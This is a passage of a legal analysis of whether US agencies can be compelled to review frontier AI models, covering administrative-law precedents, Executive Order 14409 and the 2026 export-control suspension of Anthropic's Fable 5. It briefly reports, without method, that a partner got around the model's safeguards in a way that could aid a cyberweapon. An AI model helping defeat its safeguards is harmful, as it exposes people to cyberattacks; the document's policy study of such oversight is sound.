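The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024) suggests that if a statute says an agency "may" review AI models, the agency can review every model for years without becoming obliged to review the next one. Amina Bouarfa, a US citizen, petitioned for her husband to receive an immigrant visa. By statute, officials "shall" approve such a petition if its facts are true and the marriage is real, but must refuse it if the foreign spouse has previously entered a sham marriage to get around the immigration laws. Officials approved Bouarfa's petition, then revoked the approval two years later after concluding that her husband's earlier marriage had been a sham. For revocation, the statute says instead that the Secretary of Homeland Security "may, at any time," revoke an approval for what he "deems to be good and sufficient cause".

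Immigration law bars courts from reviewing decisions that Congress has left to the Secretary's discretion, so Bouarfa had to show that this revocation was mandatory. She argued that the agency always revoked an approval once it found a sham marriage, and the government could not name an exception. The justices unanimously held that this consistent practice did not make revocation mandatory, because Congress had made the decision discretionary. If agencies lost their discretion by being consistent, they would have a reason to act arbitrarily now and then. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that discretion to revoke includes discretion to let a mistaken approval stand, and that nothing in the statute required the agency to re-examine past approvals.

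The Court decided *Bouarfa* under an immigration provision, not section 701(a)(2), and expressed no view on claims that an agency had broken constitutional or procedural rules. But it compared the Secretary's power with the one in *Webster*, and its reasoning about an agency's habitual practice does not depend on anything specific to visas.

### A discrete action that the law requires

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*SUWA*, 2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agency that had not acted, whereas the agency in *Chaney* had refused to act. The Bureau of Land Management oversees about 23 million acres in Utah, including roadless areas that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. Until Congress decides, the Bureau must manage these areas "so as not to impair" their suitability for that protection. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau was letting off-road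 vehicles damage the areas, and asked for a court order under section 706(1).

Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a claimant must identify a discrete action that the agency failed to take and that the law required it to take. He drew the first condition from the APA's definition of agency action, which lists rules, orders, licences, sanctions and relief. Each of these is a particular decision, so he read "failure to act", which ends the list, as a failure to make one of those decisions. The duty not to impair the land is compulsory, but it sets a goal and lets the Bureau choose how to meet it. A judge who ordered the Bureau to meet that goal would also have to rule on whether it had done so, and would end up supervising the day-to-day management of the land. Scalia gave another example of a broad statutory goal, a requirement that officials run a park in New Orleans in a way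 that preserves knowledge of the history of jazz.

The second condition, that the agency have a legal duty to act, comes from the words "unlawfully withheld" and from the older writ of mandamus, a court order that judges normally issued only for acts about which the official had no choice. A regulation with the force of law can create this duty, as a statute can. A claim of unreasonable delay also requires a duty because, as the Court noted, a delay cannot be unreasonable if the agency never had to act.

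The groups also relied on the Bureau's plan for one area, which stated that the land "will be monitored and closed if warranted". Federal law required the Bureau to manage land in accordance with its plans. The Court held that "will" in such a plan is not a binding commitment unless the plan clearly indicates otherwise. Plans cover years ahead and depend on money that Congress has not yet provided. Scalia also predicted that if courts enforced plans in general, the Bureau would write much vaguer ones.

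Bosse's *Norton v. SUWA and the Unraveling of Federal Public Land Planning* describes these statements as promises the Bureau had made. Scalia's prediction is plausible, and it would apply equally to AI companies deciding how much detail to put in a safety framework. But when nobody can hold an agency to its plan, the agency has the opposite incentive, to fill the plan with goals it does not intend to fund.

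Plans do bind the Bureau to the extent that a court can set aside an action that conflicts with them under section 706(2). A sentence such as "we will not open this area to vehicles before a survey" is therefore easier to enforce than "we will survey this area".

### Ordering a decision without dictating it

Sometimes the law requires an agency to decide something but leaves the content of the decision to the agency. In SUWA, Scalia gave the example of a 1996 statute that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue regulations on how telephone networks connect within six months. If the Commission had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue regulations promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them, because Congress had left that choice to the Commission.

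A court order that only requires an agency to respond can still be useful. In *In re American Rivers* (2004), conservation groups had waited more than six years for the federal energy regulator to answer a petition about the effects of hydroelectric dams on endangered fish. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. gave the regulator 45 days to respond. The answer might still be unfavourable, but the groups could then challenge it.

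If the statute sets no deadline, judges have to decide how long is too long. They mostly use six considerations from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 decision of the same appeals court, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

- A rule of reason governs how long the agency may take.
- A timetable or other sign from Congress about the expected speed can give that rule its content.
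- Delay is less tolerable when it threatens human health and welfare than when only economic regulation is at stake.
- The court should consider what a faster decision would do to the agency's other, possibly more urgent, work.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The claimant does not have to prove that the agency had an improper motive.

The third factor would help someone who wanted an agency to decide sooner about a dangerous model. The fourth often helps the agency, even one that has missed a statutory deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had taken longer than the 180 days the law allowed for decisions on generic drugs. The court refused to order faster action because an order for one manufacturer would have moved that manufacturer ahead of others in the queue without shortening the queue. In TRAC itself, the court did not order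 the Commission to decide. The Commission had assured the court that it would act, so the judges kept the case open and asked for progress reports.

### Ways around the presumption

A mandatory trigger, as in *Dunlop*, is the most direct way to overcome *Chaney*, but only Congress can create one. A claimant without one can petition the agency to make a rule, as the APA allows interested people to do. Under U.S. Supreme Court precedent, judges can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, but ordinarily cannot review its refusal to enforce one. Refusals to make rules are less common than refusals to enforce them and more likely to depend on points of law, and agencies must explain them publicly. The review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", but claimants have won under it.

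In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) ruled by five votes to four against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act provides that the agency "shall" set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 1999, private organisations asked the EPA to set such standards for greenhouse gases. The EPA replied that it had no authority over those gases, and that regulating them would be unwise even if it had. It cited the President's other climate programmes and the risk of weakening his bargaining position with developing countries.

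The majority held that the EPA did have the authority. It also rejected the agency's other reasons because they had nothing to do with whether the gases endangered anyone. The phrase "in its judgment" let the EPA use its judgment only on that question. The agency could decide that the gases posed no danger, or reasonably explain, based on the statute, why it could not or would not decide. The Court did not order it to regulate. The EPA found that the gases were dangerous in December 2009, ten years after the petition.

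A person who wants an agency to examine a particular AI model is therefore better off asking for a rule under which the agency examines every model above some threshold. The agency can probably refuse to examine a single model without having to defend its decision in court, but it would have to give reasons for refusing to make the rule, and a court could review those reasons.

The EPA's error about its own authority suggests another argument for review, which is that the agency's refusal rested on a legal mistake. In *Chaney*, the Court left open whether judges could review a refusal based solely on an agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. Justice William Brennan added to these open questions refusals to enforce a regulation still in force, refusals that violate constitutional rights, and refusals obtained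 by bribery. *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987) weakens the argument from legal error, because the Court rejected the idea that an unreviewable decision becomes reviewable whenever the agency gives a reason that a court could assess. An agency can also protect itself by adding that it would have declined anyway. The FDA did this in *Chaney* and won, but the EPA did much the same and lost because the Clean Air Act limited the reasons it could use.

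### Who may complain?

A claimant needs standing to enforce even a clear duty. In *United States v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) considered Department of Homeland Security guidelines that set priorities for arresting and deporting people. Texas and Louisiana argued that federal statutes with the word "shall" required more arrests, and that the lack of arrests cost them money for prisons and public services. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, held that the states had no standing. He relied on *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), under which a person who does not face prosecution generally cannot challenge the government's failure to prosecute someone else. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Texas* (2023), four justices joined Kavanaugh's opinion, three agreed only with the result, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

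After this ruling, a claimant cannot assume that a mandatory verb is enough. Kavanaugh limited the ruling to arrests and prosecutions, and suggested that the answer might change if Congress expressly authorised the lawsuit or if the executive wholly abandoned its duties. A court could distinguish the case because a safety review is not a prosecution, but asking an agency to investigate somebody else's model is quite similar to asking it to prosecute somebody else.

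*Massachusetts v. EPA* shows how a claimant can succeed. Massachusetts was losing coastline it owned to the rising sea, and the Clean Air Act gave it a procedural right to challenge the EPA's rejection of its petition. The Court also treated it more generously because it was a state. Someone who merely fears a new AI model has none of these advantages.

### Is inaction really different?

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners in *Chaney* should lose, but he would have let courts review an agency's refusal to enforce. Courts would then defer if the agency was honestly rationing its resources. He objected that the majority's presumption would protect an agency even if its claim to be rationing resources was a sham, or if it had ignored the request. He also rejected Rehnquist's comparison of agencies to prosecutors. Prosecutors typically deal with past crimes, he argued, while someone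 who asks an agency to act against an unsafe nuclear plant is trying to prevent an injury, often one that Congress passed the statute to prevent.

Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, set out a range of grounds on which courts could invalidate a failure to enforce the law or to issue regulations. He criticized the idea that inaction coerces nobody. Judges developed that idea when their main task was to protect property and liberty from officials, but Congress now passes many statutes to protect patients, workers and people exposed to air pollution. An agency can deprive them of that protection by doing nothing, just as it can by acting unlawfully. Biber (2008) argued in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that courts cannot draw a stable line between action and inaction. In his view, the good reason for deference is that agencies have to allocate limited resources,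 so judges should defer when a decision really involves that, whether it is called action or inaction.

Defenders of the line reply that agencies nearly always have to decide how to allocate limited resources. An agency that has to answer every complaint in court will spend its budget on the people who sue, who may not be the people in most danger. Scalia added in SUWA that judges lack the expertise and information to settle disputes about policy. Rehnquist accepted that agencies may be too timid, but thought it was up to Congress to decide whether courts should intervene.

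The argument that an agency has limited resources is weaker for reviews of frontier models than it was for the FDA, which polices an enormous number of products. Only a few companies release frontier models, so an agency could at least consider each release. The argument that judges lack the necessary expertise is stronger. A judge is poorly qualified to decide whether a model needs another month of testing, but can easily find out whether the agency ever considered it. Marshall's approach accounts for that difference better than the majority's, but it is not the law.

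### The four wordings as a federal statute

The federal government's current arrangements rest on Executive Order 14409. Suppose instead that Congress had enacted one of the four wordings from the Panel example, with a federal agency in the Panel's place.

Wording A (the agency may review any release) closely resembles the provision in *Chaney* that "authorized" the FDA to investigate, and the prisoners lost that case. A court would almost certainly refuse to order a review, however dangerous the model, and *Bouarfa* suggests that this would hold even if the agency had long reviewed every release. To win, the claimant would need to prove something like a bribe or a constitutional violation.

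Wording B (the agency will consider whether to review each release) is slightly easier to enforce, because a judge could order an agency that had ignored a release to decide whether to review it. The agency might object that "considering" is a mental process, not a discrete action, but Congress could prevent that argument by requiring a written decision. Because B sets no deadline, the claimant would have to argue about the TRAC factors while the model was already in use. Once the agency had decided against a review, *Chaney* would probably protect that decision from judicial review, because its presumption covers refusals to investigate as well as refusals to prosecute. A list of factors that the agency must consider would make judicial review much more likely.

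Wording C (the agency will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment) resembles the statute in *Dunlop* and is the only one of the four that could support an order to carry out a review. A court would probably read "will" in a statute as a command, though "shall" would be safer. The same sentence would probably be unenforceable under *SUWA* if it appeared only in an agency's own plan. The threshold also has to be a fact that a judge can check. If the duty arises only when the agency "deems" a model dangerous, the agency can avoid it much as the CIA's Director avoided judicial review in *Webster*.

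A court might not be able to enforce even C, because the APA's list of agency actions consists of decisions with some legal character, and a review that ends in a private memorandum may not be one. Congress could deal with this by requiring the agency to publish a formal finding on each model. It could also authorise particular people to sue, although they would still have to show an injury of their own.

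*Chaney* makes wording D (no release without written approval) hard for the public to enforce, even though it looks like the strictest of the four. The drug statute in that case also prohibited sales without approval, and the Court held that the ban did not oblige the FDA to act against anyone who broke it. A developer that released a model without approval would be breaking the law, but the agency could still choose to do nothing. If the agency approved a model without examining it, an injured person could challenge the approval, because that is an affirmative act like the one in *Overton Park*. But D contains no criteria for approval, so the agency would argue that there was no law to apply. The developer has the best claim under D. It has applied for a decision and loses money every week it waits, and the APA requires agencies to conclude matters presented to them within a reasonable time.

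## Does the US government owe anyone a review of a frontier model?

Congress has not enacted any of the four wordings. The federal government's plans for examining frontier models come instead from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work for him. Those officials have a duty to follow it, but they owe that duty to the President, who can waive it or revoke the whole order. For example, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

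In May, the White House called off the signing ceremony for the new order about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the President that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that parts of the industry worried a "voluntary" review could become a licensing system.

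### What the order requires

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with several other offices. They "shall" develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They "shall" also design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

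Under this framework, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They could also work with the government to choose those partners.

The mandatory verb therefore applies to building a process and designing a framework, and no clause requires anyone to test a particular model. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so an afternoon of access would comply. The order specifies what a developer may hand over but not what officials must do with it, so they could leave a model unexamined for the full 30 days. It attaches no consequence to a bad result. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon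 but was poor at hacking.

The most likely duty is to decide whether a model is covered. The order seems to assume that the government will answer a developer who asks, and it says the NSA's Director "shall" make "such a determination". But that phrase could refer to setting the general threshold rather than deciding each model's status. On either reading, the order sets no deadline for answering a developer, and a particular model's status comes up only if its developer asks.

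Section 3 of the order lets the developer choose whether a review begins. This makes the order weaker than wording A (the Panel may review any release), which lets the Panel open a review without the release team's consent. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline to take part under the order.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", which this clause rules out under section 3. However, section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of it within ten days.

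### Can an outsider sue on the order?

No one could have used the order to sue successfully if the agencies had missed the 60-day deadline, or had built the benchmark and never run it. Under section 5(c), the order does not create any right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. Presidents often include a clause like this, and courts apply it as written.

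The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a promise made in an executive order in *Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024), an unpublished judgment. Mark Moyar, a former official at the US Agency for International Development, wanted the records behind several decisions about his security clearance. A 1995 executive order required agencies to give people the documents on which they had based a refusal or revocation of clearance. That promise is far more definite than anything in Order 14409, since it specifies who must receive the documents, which documents they must receive and what triggers the duty. But the same section stated that it "creates no procedural or substantive rights", and a later section denied any right to judicial review.

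The court rejected Moyar's claim based on the order. It quoted its earlier decisions, under which courts do not review whether agencies have complied with an order that is only for internal management. It also quoted a broader statement from *California v. EPA* (2023) that such an order "is not 'law' within the meaning of the Constitution or the APA". Moyar had tried both the APA and mandamus, but the court said no type of lawsuit would help because he had no enforceable right.

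Suing the President directly would not help, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the APA covers agencies but not the President, as *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, an article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, explains. Standing is another obstacle. In a case about Trump's 2020 order on online censorship, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had suffered no concrete injury. Much like section 3, the order imposed nothing on private parties and only told officials to take preliminary steps.

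A no-rights clause prevents the order containing it from creating rights, but it cannot take away rights that people have under a statute, the Constitution or a regulation. In Moyar's case, the Defense Department had issued a manual on security clearances that gave applicants a "right" to request the records behind an unfavourable decision. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the trial judge had not considered whether Moyar could rely on rules like that one. It did not decide whether the manual covered his case or whether a court could enforce it.

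### When an agency must obey its own rules

The doctrine that might have helped Moyar comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, born in Italy, had entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He accepted that the government could lawfully deport him, but in 1948 he asked it to suspend his deportation. Under the statute, the Attorney General "may" do this for people of good character who met other conditions.

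The Attorney General had delegated this decision by regulation to a Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could dismiss. The regulations required the Board to exercise "such discretion and power" as the statute gave him. In October 1952, while Accardi's appeal was pending, the Attorney General announced a plan to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that a confidential list of a hundred such people, including him, had circulated among the Board. The Board rejected his appeal.

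The Court held, five to four, that Accardi deserved a chance to prove this. The regulations had the force of law and required the Board to use its own judgement, so the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while they remained in effect. The Court objected to the Board's alleged failure to use its discretion at all, and stressed that it was not reviewing how the Board had used it.

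Suspending a deportation was discretionary under the statute, which used only the word "may", so nobody had a right to it. But the regulation still gave Accardi a claim to have the proper body actually consider his request. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought this confused a legal right with an act of grace. He compared suspension to a pardon and described the Board as the Attorney General's own staff, whose opinions were only advisory.

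Such a claim can achieve little, as the later history of Accardi's case shows. Accardi got his hearing in the trial court, which found that the Board's members had made up their own minds. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding. Witnesses had testified that there was no list as such, and three of the five members, including the chairman, had not known that the deportation programme included Accardi when they decided his case. Justice Hugo Black objected that the Attorney General had plainly prejudged the case, and that courts should not question officials about their mental processes. Anyone trying to enforce wording B (the Panel will consider whether to review each release) would face the same problem of proof, because the best witnesses to whether the Panel really considered a release are its members.

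Someone could use the Accardi rule to enforce Order 14409 only if a regulation repeated the order's requirement that the NSA's Director "shall" make the determination. That requirement looks a little like the Board's mandate in Accardi. If the White House told the Director to leave a favoured company's model off the list, a rival might argue that the Director had not decided at all. But the order itself is not a regulation, and section 5(c) denies the rival any right under it. Even if a regulation did repeat the requirement, the agencies could remove it by validly repealing the regulation.

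### The testing agreements and the framework

The government's testing agreements with developers might also contain a binding promise of review. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under such agreements. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which NIST would "receive access to major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the department announced agreements with frontier developers in 2026 for testing before deployment.

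Agreements like these fit the Accardi rule poorly. The regulations in *Accardi* had the force of law and governed every applicant, whereas a testing agreement is a bargain between an agency and one company. An agency that agrees to receive access to a model also hasn't promised to test it, let alone to finish testing before the release date. Even if an agreement did oblige CAISI to test every model, CAISI would owe that duty to the developer, and a developer in a hurry to launch is unlikely to complain about a missed test. The public would have trouble noticing one because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements did not provide for transparency about testing.

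The framework under section 3(b) is harder to assess because the administration has kept it secret. It could in theory contain mandatory language, such as a promise that the NSA will classify a model within a fixed number of days, and *Moyar* leaves some room to argue that an internal manual can bind the agency that wrote it. But the order calls for a voluntary framework, and officials probably had good reason to copy the no-rights clause into it. In *Norton v. SUWA*, the Supreme Court declined to enforce even a published plan that used the word "will". Someone outside the framework also can't show that the agency broke a clause without having seen it. A participating developer might have a copy, and would be better placed to sue if the government had promised it an answer.

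### From the export-control letter to the secret framework

While officials were still drafting the framework, the government showed that it could stop a release without one. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first widely available model in the powerful Mythos class (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The government had reviewed Fable, though nobody had a right to that review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of testing before the launch, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations took part in attacking the model's safeguards.

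At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

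*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's and Anthropic's conflicting accounts of what prompted the export controls. Sacks says that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the method was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the government has not published its evidence.

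Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but this does little to explain why the restriction covered Canadians.

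It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply but never sees the model's weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely counterargument, that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. The essay finds this strained because the regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

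On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Under a licensing statute, applicants would normally know the answers to most of these questions before applying.

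Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company told the federal court in Washington the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the directive aside. Anthropic did not join the suit.

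Three days later, in a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce then rescinded the directive. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) dates the return of both models to July 1, nineteen days after the first letter. Legion dropped its claims within days, according to a July 7 report by Sawicki (2026), so no judge ruled on any of them.

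OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given the model "the green light" for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one.

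The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner found in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to the text.

### Challenging an export control

Legion would have had trouble using the APA. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are, with two exceptions, not subject to most of the APA. The exclusion covers the rules on notice and comment, so the APA does not require Commerce to consult the public before imposing a control. It also covers the provisions on judicial review, sections 701 to 706. A company therefore cannot use the APA to argue that a licence requirement is arbitrary, and someone who believes Commerce ought to restrict a dangerous model cannot use it to argue that the department has unlawfully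 withheld a decision. The second claim would probably have failed under *Chaney* anyway.

The exclusion follows an older pattern. The National Academies noted that, under the previous export statute, exporters could obtain judicial review of a penalty far more easily than of an ordinary administrative decision. This is little help to an AI developer, which would have to defy the order and risk prosecution to improve its chances of judicial review.

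A claimant could still try to get around section 4821. Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). If access to a model is not an export, Commerce was arguably not exercising a function under the export statute, and the exclusion would not apply. The government would answer that this reading leaves the exclusion with little effect, since anyone who disagrees with a control can call it unauthorised. Constitutional objections have a better chance, because the Supreme Court allowed them in *Webster v. Doe* even though it would not review the other claims. Legion also argued in its complaint that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from restriction.

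Whatever the merits, Legion had the kind of injury that courts recognise. It had a contract to use Fable 5, the government's order cut off that use, and a ruling against the order could have restored it. Standing thus favours the people whom a restriction burdens over the people whom a missing review might endanger. (Anthropic had its own injuries from the directive, but it had more to gain from negotiating. It was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.)

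Commerce kept the models offline for less than three weeks and lifted the directive before a court could decide whether the department had the power to issue it. Commerce could therefore issue the same directive again and make the same arguments for it.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events amount to de facto licensing. It says the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. It adds that experts across the political spectrum use the same description. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one in *Lawfare*, so they count as one source. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which is not campaigning on the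 issue, also describes the order as voluntary "in form" while stressing how much official machinery it creates around the period before a release.

The administration's case rests on the text of section 3(c) and the events of June. The administration had reason to think someone had defeated Fable's safeguards, it asked Anthropic to act first, and it lifted the controls once the two sides had worked on the problem. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

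Section 3(c) only prevents officials from relying on section 3 to create a licensing requirement, so the Center for American Progress overstates one point when it calls the government's conduct a stark contradiction of that clause. Commerce relied on export law, and section 5(a) leaves such powers alone. The June 12 letter is legally weak under the export statute rather than section 3(c).

The Center's reading of how developers now have to behave is more convincing. A company that had watched Anthropic lose two products overnight would be reckless to refuse a request from the same government two weeks later. Altman's message is the best evidence, because it shows that OpenAI changed its launch plan for a reason it plainly disliked. But that evidence covers only one release by one company. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether developers have needed the government's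 approval for every major model since.

"Licensing" may even be too generous a word. An applicant for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria and who decides, and can often expect a reasoned refusal and an appeal. A developer that delays a launch at the government's request has not applied for anything, so it cannot demand a decision. The order's 30-day limit doesn't help, since section 5(c) prevents the developer from enforcing it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

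This arrangement offers even less to someone who worries that the government examines too little. The administration can in practice delay a model until it is satisfied, but it has no duty to examine one. If officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release without testing it, they would have broken no promise to the public. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the executive restricts a model. Those safeguards would have helped Legion, but they would not help anyone who complains that the government never examined a model.

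## Does the due process guarantee give anyone a right to a review?

The no-rights clause in Order 14409 leaves constitutional rights intact, so someone who wants the government to examine a model might turn to the Fifth Amendment. It forbids the federal government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Neither amendment binds private companies, so an AI developer's internal committee owes nobody due process when it handles a release.

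Courts decide these claims in two steps. They first ask whether the government has deprived the claimant of a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. If it hasn't, the claim fails, no matter how careless the officials were. If it has, the court decides what process the claimant should have received, and when. It usually applies the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the claimant's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. People who want the government to hold a review tend to lose at the first step.

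### Entitlements and hopes

The Supreme Court set out the test for property in two 1972 cases about college teachers. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a Wisconsin state university had hired David Roth for one academic year and then declined to rehire him, without giving reasons or a hearing. State law left that choice to the university. The Court held that a benefit is a person's property only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Needing it, wanting it or having a one-sided expectation of it is not enough. The entitlement must come from a source other than the Constitution, such as a statute or a contract. Neither Wisconsin law nor Roth's contract entitled him to a second year, so the university owed him no hearing.

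Robert Sindermann, the teacher in *Perry v. Sindermann*, also worked on one-year contracts, at a junior college in Texas. The college had no formal tenure system, but it told teachers in its faculty guide that it wanted them to feel they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court held that Sindermann should have the chance to prove that the college's policies and practices amounted to tenure. If he proved it, the college would owe him a hearing, though not necessarily his job.

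*Sindermann* is the most helpful precedent for someone relying on an agency's informal assurances, but it requires a mutual understanding about a benefit that belongs to the claimant. A developer might reach such an understanding with an agency about the developer's own model, but a third party would struggle to show one. The Court also held in *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), a clemency case, that a consistent practice is not enough.

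*Kentucky Department of Corrections v. Thompson* (1989) explains how to find an entitlement in a set of rules. Prisoners wanted a hearing whenever their prison turned a visitor away. The Court looked for standards that limited the officials' choice, and for mandatory language requiring a particular outcome once those standards were met. Kentucky's rules had standards in the form of a list of reasons for excluding a visitor, such as a clear and probable danger to the prison's security. But the rules didn't require a particular outcome, because staff could still admit a visitor who fit the list or exclude one who did not. The prisoners therefore had no protected interest in the visits.

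Under this test, if a law provided that an agency "shall approve" any model that passes certain tests, a developer whose model passed them would have an entitlement to approval. Wording D (no release without written approval) would not create an entitlement, because it contains no standards and does not require anyone to approve a release.

The Court abandoned this method for most prison cases in *Sandin v. Conner* (1995). A Hawaii prison had put DeMont Conner in disciplinary segregation for 30 days after refusing to let him call witnesses. The five-justice majority asked instead whether the punishment was an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life, and held that it was not. They objected that looking for mandatory words discouraged prisons from writing rules to restrain their staff, since each "shall" could lead to a lawsuit. Justice Scalia made a similar prediction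 about land-use plans in *Norton v. SUWA*. *Sandin* concerns prisoners' liberty, and courts still look for standards and mandatory language when someone claims a government benefit as property.

### A promise of procedure

A review is a procedure, and in *Olim v. Wakinekona* (1983) the Court held that a promised procedure is not in itself a protected interest. Hawaii's prison regulations promised inmates a hearing by an impartial committee before certain transfers. Delbert Wakinekona argued that the committee that recommended sending him to a prison in California was not impartial, because it had also conducted the earlier inquiry in which other inmates named him as a troublemaker.

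The Court ruled against Wakinekona six to three without deciding whether the committee was biased. The regulations set no standards for the official who made the final decision, so Wakinekona had no entitlement to stay in Hawaii that a hearing could protect. The promise of a hearing did not create one because, in the Court's words, "process is not an end in itself". A state may promise hearings for its own reasons, and breaking such a promise does not always violate the Constitution.

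Under this reasoning, a constitutional claim based on wording B (the Panel will consider whether to review each release) fails, even if a government agency takes the Panel's place. A claim based on wording C (the Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment) probably fails too. Wording C is mandatory, but it requires only an examination, which is itself a procedure.

One could object that a hearing like Wakinekona's helps an official decide correctly about the person being heard, while a safety review is closer to a service, like a fire inspection for a building's residents. I find no reason in *Olim* to rule out an entitlement to a service.

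 The harder obstacle is the Court's later treatment of police protection, which is a service of just that kind.

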